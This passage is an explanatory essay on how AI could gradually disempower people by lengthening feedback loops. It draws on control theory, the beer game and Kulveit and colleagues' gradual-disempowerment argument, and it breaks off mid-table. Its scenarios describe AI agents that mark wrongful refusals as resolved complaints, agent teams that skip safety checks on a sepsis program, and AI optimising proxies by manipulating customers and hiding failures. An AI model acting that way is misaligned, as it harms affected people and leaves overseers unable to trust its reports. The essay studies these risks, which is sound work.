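# How people could lose control of AI-driven outcomes as feedback grows more distant, and whether the loss could become irreversible

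## How do people steer large systems, and what puts distance between them and the results?

People keep some control over economies, states and large organisations because they can see results, judge them and push for something different. Voters remove governments, customers stop buying, and courts overturn decisions. AI systems are now taking over many of the steps between people and results. They read applications, set prices, write software and summarise what happened for whoever is formally in charge. Some researchers argue that this could leave people too far from results to correct them, even if each AI system does roughly what its operator asked and none tries to seize power. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and about the harder question of whether a society that had lost control this way could regain it.

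### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which someone sees a result, judges it and acts to change the next result. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control-engineering textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, describes a similar basic loop of sensing, computation and actuation. It calls a system "open loop" when something breaks the cycle. An oven on a timer runs open loop because it stops after forty minutes whether the bread is raw or burnt. A cook can close the loop by checking the bread through the glass and adjusting the dial.

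In *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997, later reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly), the systems analyst Donella Meadows wrote that a correcting loop needs a goal, a way to detect departures from it, and a response. A home heating system has all three (the thermostat's setting, the thermometer and the furnace) and can't regulate the temperature if it loses any one. The loop must also be strong enough for the job. The same system won't keep a room warm on a winter day with every window open.

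Correcting feedback pushes a system back toward a goal. Self-reinforcing feedback pushes it further in the direction it is already going. For example, savings earn interest, which then earns more interest. Similarly, eroded soil supports fewer plants, and with fewer roots to hold it, more soil washes away. Engineers call correcting feedback "negative" and self-reinforcing feedback "positive", whether or not the outcome is good. Steering a system means changing its direction on purpose and in time for the change to matter. This depends on correcting feedback that is strong enough to counteract the forces pushing the system off course.

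In a kitchen, one person sees what is happening, judges it and acts on it, but hardly anyone does all three in a country. A patient sees that the local clinic has closed, a journalist works out why, a voter judges the government for it two years later, and a new minister acts through several layers of officials.

### Feedback distance

Feedback distance is a working term for how much delay, how many intermediaries and how much lost information separate a result from the people who could correct it. No discipline has adopted the term, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. Delay is the time before any of those people learns of the result. Intermediaries are the people, organisations or machines that pass on information about the result. Lost information is whatever they drop, blur or replace with a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what people care about,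 as a test score does for learning.

How long feedback takes and how much it leaves out can vary separately. A dashboard may refresh every second and still omit the one fact its reader needs.

Meadows proposed requiring any town or company that draws water from a river to place its intake just downstream of its own outflow pipe, which would bring the distance between its actions and their results close to zero. She also described a real case in which information alone seems to have cut pollution substantially. In 1986 the US government required factories that released hazardous air pollutants to report their emissions publicly. The requirement included no limits or fines, and by 1990 emissions had fallen 40%. Meadows gives no comparison group, so the reporting rule may not account for the whole drop.

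The closest published idea comes from research on food and trade. *Distant agricultural landscapes* (Clapp, 2014) draws on Thomas Princen's concept of "distance" between a good's producers and consumers, which includes physical distance, cultural distance (how little buyers know about how the good is produced), unequal bargaining power, and the number of intermediaries. Clapp argues that as a supply chain lengthens, less information about production survives each exchange. Powerful firms can then more easily shift environmental and social harms onto others, because nobody can trace the damage on a particular piece of farmland to a particular buyer or investor. *On the importance of tightening feedback loops for sustainable development* (Milestad, Jansson and Sundkvist) also lists distancing among the trends that can mask signals from unhealthy ecosystems.

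Feedback distance includes the intermediaries and loss of information described in this literature. It also includes delay, which is not on Princen's list. It excludes bargaining power, which concerns who can act rather than who can see the results.

### Seeing without power, and power without sight

People often confuse knowing about a problem with having the authority to fix it. A nurse may spot a wrong dose at once but have no authority to change the prescription. A minister with full authority to cancel a programme may be told only that it is on schedule, and more authority would not help.

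In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* treated control and communication in living things and machines as one subject, used two illnesses to make the same distinction. Paralysis leaves a patient unable to move. In locomotor ataxia, the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient still cannot stand up because the body sends back no reliable signal about its position. "Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote, and being able to stop a machine is of little use to people who do not know that they should.

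Wiener's article is an early statement of the worry about AI and distant feedback. He argued that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, if it works faster than they can understand what it is doing, because their criticism then arrives after the task is over. He compared this to a driver who senses the wall only after the car has hit it. The danger is greatest where the machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". Wiener concluded that people should then be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

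In one of his illustrations, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off on any day in those six months, so the machine's speed did not prevent him from stopping it.

Wiener argued from principle and had no data on organisations. His examples were fables and the game-playing programs of his day, some of which could beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also saw that a process can be too slow for people to follow, because a person living through political history or the growth of science can take in only a small part of it. Both problems could plausibly occur together, if single decisions were too quick for anyone to check and added up to a change too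 slow for anyone in office to notice.

### One mistake in three offices

A hypothetical benefits office shows how the parts work together. It receives 2,000 applications for housing support a month. In about sixty of them, the address on the bank statement differs from the address on the lease, usually because the applicant has just moved. The rules allow this difference, so it is wrong to refuse an application because of it.

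At first, twenty caseworkers interview the applicants and decide. Five of them misread the rule, and each gets about three files a month that it affects, so the office wrongly refuses about fifteen people a month. One of them comes back to the same desk within a week, holding a receipt from the removal company. The caseworker who refused her can reopen the file that afternoon, and a colleague may overhear and point out the rule. A tired or prejudiced caseworker can still send her away, and then she will have to appeal. But the person who made the error hears about it from the person it hurt, and has the authority to correct it.

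Then the office buys software that scores each application for fraud risk, and an address mismatch adds enough points to trigger a refusal. Caseworkers can override the score if they write a justification. Suppose they do so for ten of the sixty. Fifty people a month are now wrongly refused, all for the same reason. The applicant with the receipt learns of her refusal as quickly as before, but the letter cites a score. The caseworker who takes her call, now in the nurse's position, may well see what went wrong but can correct only her file. Only the vendor or a policy team in another building can change the points, and they find out about the problem when somebody notices a pattern in the appeals, perhaps half a year later.

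Finally, the office hands the work to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The agents collect documents, decide cases, write the letters and answer complaints. One manager watches a dashboard that shows cases closed, average handling time, cost per case and complaints resolved. All sixty applicants are refused. When one of them complains, an agent rereads the file, finds the same mismatch, politely explains the refusal and marks the complaint as resolved. The manager could halt the whole system with one instruction, but the month's figures look good and she sees no reason to. If the first appeal takes nine months to reach a tribunal, the agents will have wrongly refused 540 households by then, and the judge will be hearing only one of those cases.

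The automated office is not necessarily the worst of the three. Agents that applied the rule correctly would refuse none of the sixty, which is better than the original caseworkers managed. Agents would also leave records, so once somebody asked the right question, a search could find all 540 files in minutes, whereas the caseworkers' mistakes would have stayed scattered through the cabinets. Feedback distance affects who discovers an error and how long it lasts, which is separate from how often errors happen. A system can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

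Real offices are moving in this direction. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), a trade-press report from July, described US state governments using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reported that agents were taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation. These reports are evidence of adoption, but they don't establish that staff have stopped reviewing refusals.

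The appeal, the last signal left in the automated office, is changing as well. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of AI tools causing surges in what the public sends to government. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. A chatbot can draft an appeal that the woman with the receipt would never have written herself, but her appeal joins a longer queue. Governments' quickest remedies are fees and similar obstacles, which Schmitz and colleagues warn often make access less equal. A fee on appeals would shorten the queue partly by deterring people with a good case.

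### In, on and out of the loop

Three common labels describe people's roles in such systems. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete an action until a person decides or approves it, as when a caseworker signs off on each scored application. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can notice and intervene before the result takes hold.

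The labels can overstate a person's control when that person lacks the relevant information or doesn't use it. The manager with the dashboard is formally on the loop, but she is out of it for wrongful refusals because nothing on her screen would prompt her to act. A caseworker who approves every score without opening the file is in the loop in name only.

*Keep humans in the loop*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "loop" in the engineering sense of a feedback loop, whose operator can be a person, an AI, a bureaucracy or a piece of simple logic. On that reading, the loop in the benefits office continues after the caseworkers leave. The agents can go on sensing, judging and adjusting toward shorter handling times and more resolved complaints, but the office has lost the people who would have judged its results by whether the right applicants got housing support.

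### Kinds of influence, and ways of losing it

The caseworkers' departure also removes a restraint on the director that has little to do with information. *Explicit influence* is influence people use on purpose, such as voting, buying, striking or suing. *Implicit influence* is influence people have because a system cannot run without their work, taxes or cooperation. Suppose a new director had ordered the twenty caseworkers to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood. Some would have stalled, leaked the memo or resigned, and a sensible director would have anticipated that. Agents that follow orders remove this restraint, though nobody voted to remove it. Explicit influence needs feedback, because people have to learn of a result before they can object to it. Implicit influence restrains a director even when no outsider is looking, so without it, restraining the director depends much more on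 what outsiders can see.

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and it can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of influence shrinks compared with that of AI systems or the institutions that run on them, whatever happens to living standards. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can do less than they could before, in the worst case too little to secure food and shelter. For example, people might direct 60 units of a 100-unit economy. If the economy grows to 2,000 units and they direct 120, they command twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people happy in an expertly managed society. Whether that would count as a loss depends on how much one values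 being in charge as well as being comfortable. Comfortable people with a 6% share may also have no means of defending their comfort if the management changes.

People could lose influence to AI in several ways. In a sudden AI takeover, an AI system or a group of them seizes control against human wishes, so there is an adversary and a moment when it happens. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales) describes another possibility, in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power and disempowers everybody else. That group is still steering, and may have excellent feedback. Gradual disempowerment, a term that entered AI research in early 2025, does not require anyone to seize power. Firms, agencies and households each hand over tasks for reasons that make sense to them, and together these decisions produce drift, a gradual movement away from what people want that nobody chose as a whole.

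These routes can also combine. A director who wants to use a benefits office against one neighbourhood will find it easier if somebody else replaced the twenty people who might have refused, even if that was done years earlier and purely to save money.

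## Why do delay, intermediaries and missing information weaken correction?

In the benefits office, only the policy team could change the fraud score, and it learned of wrongful refusals about six months late. Suppose the team adjusts the score every month, loosening it when appeals show that it is too strict and tightening it when fraud losses show that it is too lenient. Because each month's appeals concern decisions made about six months earlier, appeals against the old, stricter version keep arriving after the team has loosened the score enough. If the team trusts them, it keeps loosening. The resulting fraud losses are also about six months old when the team sees them, so it then tightens the score for too long.

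### How much delay a correction can survive

Control engineers can work out when this kind of overcorrection dies down. Let x be the deviation of the score from the right setting, T the delay, and k the speed of correction, here the share of the reported deviation that the team removes per month. The deviation then follows the equation

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

Today's correction depends on what the deviation was T months ago. Whether the deviation settles depends only on k multiplied by T. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives two thresholds, kT = 1/e (about 0.37) and kT = π/2 (about 1.57). According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020), the deviation shrinks smoothly to zero when kT is at most 1/e. Between the two thresholds, it overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die down. Above π/2, the swings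 keep growing.

With a six-month delay, the team can remove up to about 6% of the reported deviation per month without overshooting, or up to about 26% if it accepts some swings. At 40%, it would make things steadily worse, and the office would be better off if the team did nothing. If the delay doubles to a year, both limits halve. Long delays therefore force people to correct gently and slowly, but in this simple case a patient team always corrects the deviation eventually.

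Patience stops working if the deviation also grows by itself. This could happen if the vendor retrained the fraud score on its own past refusals, so that a strict score produced more "confirmed" fraud and became stricter still. If the deviation grows at rate a, the equation becomes

dx/dt = a · x(t) − k · x(t − T)

The correction now has to be faster than the growth, so k must exceed a. But the delay still limits how large k can safely be. As the delay T gets longer, that limit falls towards a, reaching it when aT = 1. Beyond that point, no correction in proportion to the reported deviation will work.

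A deviation that doubles every 6 months has a growth rate of 0.116 per month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 6), so it allows a delay of at most 8.7 months. One that doubles every 3 years allows about 52 months. These figures illustrate the formula and don't forecast anything. The margin also becomes thin well before the limit, as the 6-month case shows:

| Delay | Slowest correction that works (per month) | Fastest correction that works (per month) |
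|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12% | 71% |
| 4 months | 12% | 32% |
| 6 months | 12% | 19% |
| 8 months | 12% | 13% |
| 9 months | none | none |

With an eight-month delay, a team that didn't know the growth rate very precisely would need luck to choose a speed that works.

The 8.7-month limit applies to a simple controller that corrects in proportion to the last report. A controller that also takes account of how fast the deviation is changing can tolerate a longer delay. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that when deviations grow in this way and the length of the delay is uncertain, every controller with a fixed linear rule has some maximum delay it can tolerate. For a single growing deviation the maximum is 2/a, twice the limit above, or 17 months for the deviation that doubles every six months. They warn that the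 controller they used to approach this maximum is not a practical design. They also cite proofs that linear controllers whose rule changes over time can tolerate any delay. For more complicated systems, the largest tolerable delay was in general still an unsolved problem when Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) worked on it in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*.

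### What people do with late results

Officials may fail to allow for a delay even though, unlike linear controllers, they might see it coming. The best-known evidence that people tend not to allow for delays is the beer game, which the MIT management researcher John Sterman analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they order beer from the next player up the chain, and both orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case of unfilled orders costs a dollar. Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week.

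Sterman's teams had average costs of $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have produced. The players reacted to their empty shelves and gave too little weight to beer they had already ordered but not yet received, so they ordered it again. Orders swung more widely at each step up the supply chain, and many players afterwards blamed erratic customers.

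Even when Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue (2006) told players the odds of each level of demand in advance, the swings still grew larger further up the chain. Letting all the players see one another's stock reduced the swings but did not remove them. In a similar single-player task, Ernst Diehl and Sterman (1995) found that performance fell further below the optimum as delays grew longer and side effects stronger. Berndt Brehmer and Robert Allard (1991) had participants direct simulated fire brigades. Late reports badly hurt the participants' results, although they could have compensated by letting the brigades act on their own initiative.

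The beer game is also an argument for automation, since a simple rule would have beaten the human teams by a factor of ten. But Sterman knew the exact costs and delays and could choose the rule's settings to suit them, an advantage that real policies rarely have.

Experience improves judgment only under certain conditions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the field is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. A nurse on a ward sees how hundreds of patients fare within days. An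 official whose policies take five years to show results might see only four or five results in a career, and would struggle to separate each policy's effects from those of everything else that happened in those years.

### What intermediaries do to a signal

Small losses add up along a chain of intermediaries. If five people in a row each pass on 80% of the serious problems they hear about, only about a third of those problems reach the top. The data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that someone who works only from the previous report cannot restore what it left out. They would have to go and look for themselves. A good intermediary can still be very useful, because an official with 2,000 files may learn more from an honest one-paragraph summary than from the files themselves.

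Splitting up the work also affects whether anyone looks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this in AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that caught 27 of them, the minimum for the safety goal, and treated nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

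Teams of agents more often fell short on safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from its model's capability or from how the model behaves alone.

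Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs for signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they discovered it. Across all five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. In the recommender runs they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed how much the agents checked but did not control it, so even the 84% figure does not prove that less checking caused the worse results.

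Every agent could easily have found the information, since they all shared the same workspace and could have run the whole program, but no agent had the job of running it. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The written requirements alone did not lead to more testing, and seem instead to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules.

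All the models came from one company, and the agents were cooperative and had no history together. Human organisations have other reasons not to check, including the time and money it takes. But the result fits the earlier distinction between seeing a problem and having the power to fix it, since the arrangement that worked best let the same agent do both.

### How much information correction needs

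When a deviation grows by itself, people need a minimum rate of information to keep it within bounds. If it multiplies by a factor A in each period, they must receive more than log₂ A bits per period, a result called the data-rate theorem, which *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) recounts. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (2009), credit Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter with the version for disturbances of limited size, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans with the version for disturbances of any size. When a system has several growing parts, the minimum rate is the sum of the minimum rates for each part, as Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg write in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (2003).

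Suppose a programme's spending is off target by an amount that doubles every month, so that log₂ A is exactly 1. The official in charge knows only that the error lies within a range $200,000 wide. Over the next month, the doubling widens this range to $400,000, and new surprises add another $50,000. If her monthly report contains only the word "over" or "under", it cuts the range in half, to $225,000, and she corrects for the midpoint. The range is $250,000 a month later and $500,000 after a year, even though she has made no mistakes.

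If the report can instead use three words, "over", "near" and "under", each covering a third of the range, the range falls to $150,000 in the first month and $117,000 in the second, then settles near $50,000. The third word is enough to keep the budget under control, which two words could not do. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) gives the general rule that the controller needs one more distinct message than the whole-number part of A, so it needs three when A is 2.

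Missing reports do similar damage. Minero and colleagues connect the theorem to an earlier result on lost messages. If each report has some chance of being lost but otherwise arrives complete, nobody can keep the average squared error finite once that chance exceeds a critical rate. For an error that doubles each month, the squared error quadruples, so the critical rate is one report in four.

Almost any dashboard delivers far more than one bit a month, but only bits about the thing that is growing count towards the theorem's minimum. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) makes this precise for systems without random disturbances, where information must flow from the unstable part of the system into the observations at a rate above the minimum. If wrongful refusals were growing, the benefits manager's figures on handling times would not count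 towards that rate.

### When the indicators improve and the world doesn't

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a whole society with the benefits manager's problem in the first part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that people can pursue a goal by trial and error if they can measure success easily and soon. They can learn to persuade someone to vote for a candidate this way, but no quick measurement shows whether they have helped that person work out if the candidate would bring about the society he or she wants. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people pursue measurable goals and how well they pursue other goals, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever scores well.

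One of his pairs is reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that victims report six crimes in ten. Ten hours of police work can prevent one crime, which lowers the reported total by 0.6 on average. Two hours spent making reporting more tedious deters one victim from reporting, which lowers the total by 1. A hundred hours of prevention therefore removes 6 reports, while a hundred hours of discouraging victims removes 50. The reported total is a fair proxy as long as the police consider only ways to prevent crime. It stops being one when a person or a piece of software searches more widely for anything that lowers the number, and a better search finds ways to discourage reporting sooner.

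Christiano thinks people would manage for a while by noticing such failures, improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. As the systems grew more complex, these repairs would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people would hand them to AI systems that also pursued something measurable by trial and error. Companies would still report profits, but increasingly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would make people feel safe by hiding their failures. People would in fact get richer for a time, so well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have "gone off the rails".

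In Christiano's scenario, optimisation distorts the report itself, unlike in the budget example, where the report was vague but not misleading. The indicators therefore become less informative just as people come to rely on them more.

Christiano meant the scenario to show what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The AI researcher Carl Shulman replied there that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to reverse the gradual loss of control. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that easily measured goals have a much larger advantage in machine learning than they do among people and their institutions. Christiano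 supports this with plausible examples but no measurements. AI could also reduce this advantage by making some important things cheaper to measure. For example, an AI agent could phone every applicant six months after the benefits office refused them and ask where they are living. No office could afford to do this with human staff, and it is unclear whether anyone would pay for an agent to do it.

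### Can prediction replace feedback?

Probably the best technical objection to the argument about delay is that good forecasts can compensate for late feedback. People driving a familiar road turn the wheel before they feel the kerb. With a good enough model of what happens next, they can act on a forecast and use the later feedback to confirm it. Engineers have built controllers on the same principle since the 1950s. If AI systems forecast well, they might make up for much of the delay they introduce.

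The standard design for delayed feedback is the Smith predictor. A model of the process runs alongside the real one, and the controller acts on the model's estimate of the present instead of waiting for the measurement. When the measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's estimate for that moment and adjusts. *Beyond the PI Controllers in First-Order Time-Delay Systems* (Martelli, 2007) compares this design with ordinary feedback and with Martelli's own controller, which performed best. Martelli's controller makes the large move from prediction alone whenever the target changes, but it still switches to feedback once the error is small.

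The delay limits above would disappear with a perfect model, exact measurements and no surprises, but growth magnifies the errors of an imperfect model. Suppose a team believes that a deviation doubles every six months when it really doubles every five. If a year-old report puts the deviation at 100, the team estimates that it is now 400, but the true figure is 528, about a third higher. If the report is two years old, the team estimates 1,600 and the true figure is nearly 2,800. The estimate also leaves out any surprise that happened after the last report, and the effect of that surprise has been growing since. Uncertainty about the system also raises the amount of information needed for correction, because the controller has to allow for faster growth than expected. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) works out the minimum for simple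 systems with such uncertainty.

So somebody still has to compare the model with results to find out that it is wrong, but they don't always have to wait for the final outcome. A five-year forecast usually implies something about the next three months, so a miss after three months is useful evidence. Forecasters can also test a model on past cases, at least while the future resembles the past. A good model can therefore turn one long feedback loop into several short ones.

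Relying on short-term results works only if those results are real. If the AI agents that recommended a policy also forecast its effects and compile the figures on its results, the forecast and the figures can agree while both are wrong. For a housing policy, a tenants' group that counted evictions itself might be a better check than a more accurate model.

### From simple equations to societies

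The equations describe single quantities that respond in proportion to a push, whereas societies have many interacting loops, and the people in them learn, bargain and change their goals. The simple cases still deserve attention because, as Haskovec notes, the basic delay equation approximates many more complicated models in biology and physics when they are close to a steady state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports a similar result for the data-rate theorem. The information needed to hold a nonlinear system at an equilibrium point matches the formula for its linear approximation there. But keeping a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods solve all three for linear systems. The linear results are therefore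 least applicable to a society that has already drifted far from equilibrium.

A deviation also can't keep growing forever. A fraud-scoring system can reject at most all of its applicants, so a deviation that grows without limit in an equation may level off in practice, though at a harmful level. People might then have plenty of time to notice and correct it, if they still had the means.

News in a society also arrives at many different times, and a few early signals make overcorrection much less dangerous. The woman with the removal receipt came back within a week, while the first appeal took months. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, so that many reports arrive early and fewer and fewer arrive late. Without self-driven growth, the delay equation then becomes the equation for a spring with friction, whose swings always die down, however long the average delay and however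 hard people correct.

They don't protect people from a deviation that grows by itself. In that case, the same algebra gives a limit of 1/a on the average delay, as it did when every report was equally late. The relation between delay and growth is therefore less fragile than the rest of the model. Applying it to a real society would require knowing how fast the drift was growing and how late the news of it was, and there is no accepted estimate of either for a gradual loss of human influence.

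## What is the argument that whole societies could lose the ability to steer?

Early news of a problem is little use to people who have lost the means to act on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could leave whole societies in that condition. A longer version of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
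2. People keep them that way through explicit influence, such as voting, and through implicit influence, which comes from being needed.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
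6. If they drift far enough together, people end up disempowered.

The abstract adds that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". That needs its own support, because somebody could accept all six claims and still expect people to regain their influence, as they have before.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming only that present institutions broadly produce what people want, not that they are just or satisfy everyone. Even this is open to doubt. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the US and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other researchers dispute how to interpret this result, partly because rich and average Americans agree on most questions. The argument can still hold if institutions serve people poorly today, as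 long as things could get much worse, but people would then have less influence to defend in the first place.

### Wages and customers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Some other measures show labour's share falling since about 2000. The first figure is a share of spending and the second a share of income, so they needn't add up to 100%. In such an economy, people mostly make things for other people. Someone buying a coffee relies on farmers, agronomists, drivers and baristas who are mostly looking after their own interests, and she can pay them because somebody else needs her work.

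Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, but people still decided which tasks were worth doing, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI could take over those decisions too, leaving people with no better job to move to. Most income would then no longer go to workers. Unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, households would have less to spend, and companies would focus on customers that still had money, including other companies run by AI.

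Deliberate pressure on companies would weaken as well. Today a company with a bad reputation may have to pay more to attract good staff, and a union can stop production. A harmful business that could hire competent AI workers would face neither problem. Boycotts would also have less effect, because human customers would make up a smaller share of the market.

Wages might give poor warning of this. In a simplified projection based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They can rise because the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and the people who do them can charge more. A government that watched wages to learn whether automation was hurting workers would see good news until shortly before the collapse.

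The economic mechanism depends on AI replacing most human work. If AI only makes workers more productive, or if people keep paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians, wages could keep much of their present role. But selling personal services to one another would give people little influence over the parts of the economy that no longer employed them.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Most governments get much of their money from people's work. They also need people to fight, keep order and run offices. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to its soldiers' families.

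Dependence on people also lets individuals refuse orders, as the caseworkers in the benefits office could. Police officers and soldiers can refuse far more serious orders. Even a dictator needs guards, and takes a risk by mistreating the population they come from.

AI could loosen each of these ties. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do the work of informers and soldiers, and might let a government stop a protest before it formed. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue throughout. Ministers would still formally make decisions, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A committee that wanted to check the answers might need more AI to understand them.

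Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work and bear the consequences. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while relying on human participation, but argue that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. The implicit influence people have from being needed therefore provides only minimal protection, and much of the decent treatment that citizens of democracies enjoy must come from institutions they have built in addition, such as courts, elections and a free press.

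### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in evolutionary terms, with ideas, habits and values competing to spread. So far, all of these have needed people to carry them. Recipes and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but those that ruined their carriers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

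AI systems can now write, select and pass on cultural material, so an idea might spread among them whether or not it is good for people. One example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that appeared in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, then adopted a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

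AI's speed could cause trouble even if people remained the audience. Companies already test versions of their content to find the most addictive ones, and AI could search through many more. Societies took years to become wary of spam and social media algorithms, and they might not have that long to learn about each new kind of manipulation.

A culture can also thrive while losing influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America use digital tools to produce more elaborate traditional work and reach a wider audience, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position, with people producing plenty of good work but having little influence over the direction of the wider culture.

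The claim about culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Culture has no measure equivalent to labour's share of GDP, so a decline in human influence over it would be hard to show, and one chatbot persona is weak evidence for a change in how ideas survive.

### How failures spread and remedies backfire

Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show how failure in one system can spread to others. The industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. People usually expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state, but companies can also influence both by lobbying officials and buying advertising. The economy, the state and culture all face competitive pressure to delegate more to AI, so these checks may weaken at the same time.

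But the industry needed people to run its campaign, and some of them turned against it. A paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson secretly copied internal documents, and in 1994 the public learned from them much of what the company had long known about nicotine. A company using AI agents for the same work might be able to act on the same bad incentive with fewer people who could expose it. Regulators can use AI too, for instance to read millions of internal documents that no human team could get through. AI's effect on bad incentives therefore depends partly on whether the people policing them get tools as good as those of the people exploiting them.

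Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one system to repair another can shift the burden onto the system doing the repair. Their main example is redistribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60, and taxes all income at 30%. Automation later triples output and cuts total wages to 15. The government raises its tax on profits to 50% and pays 100 units to households.

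| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
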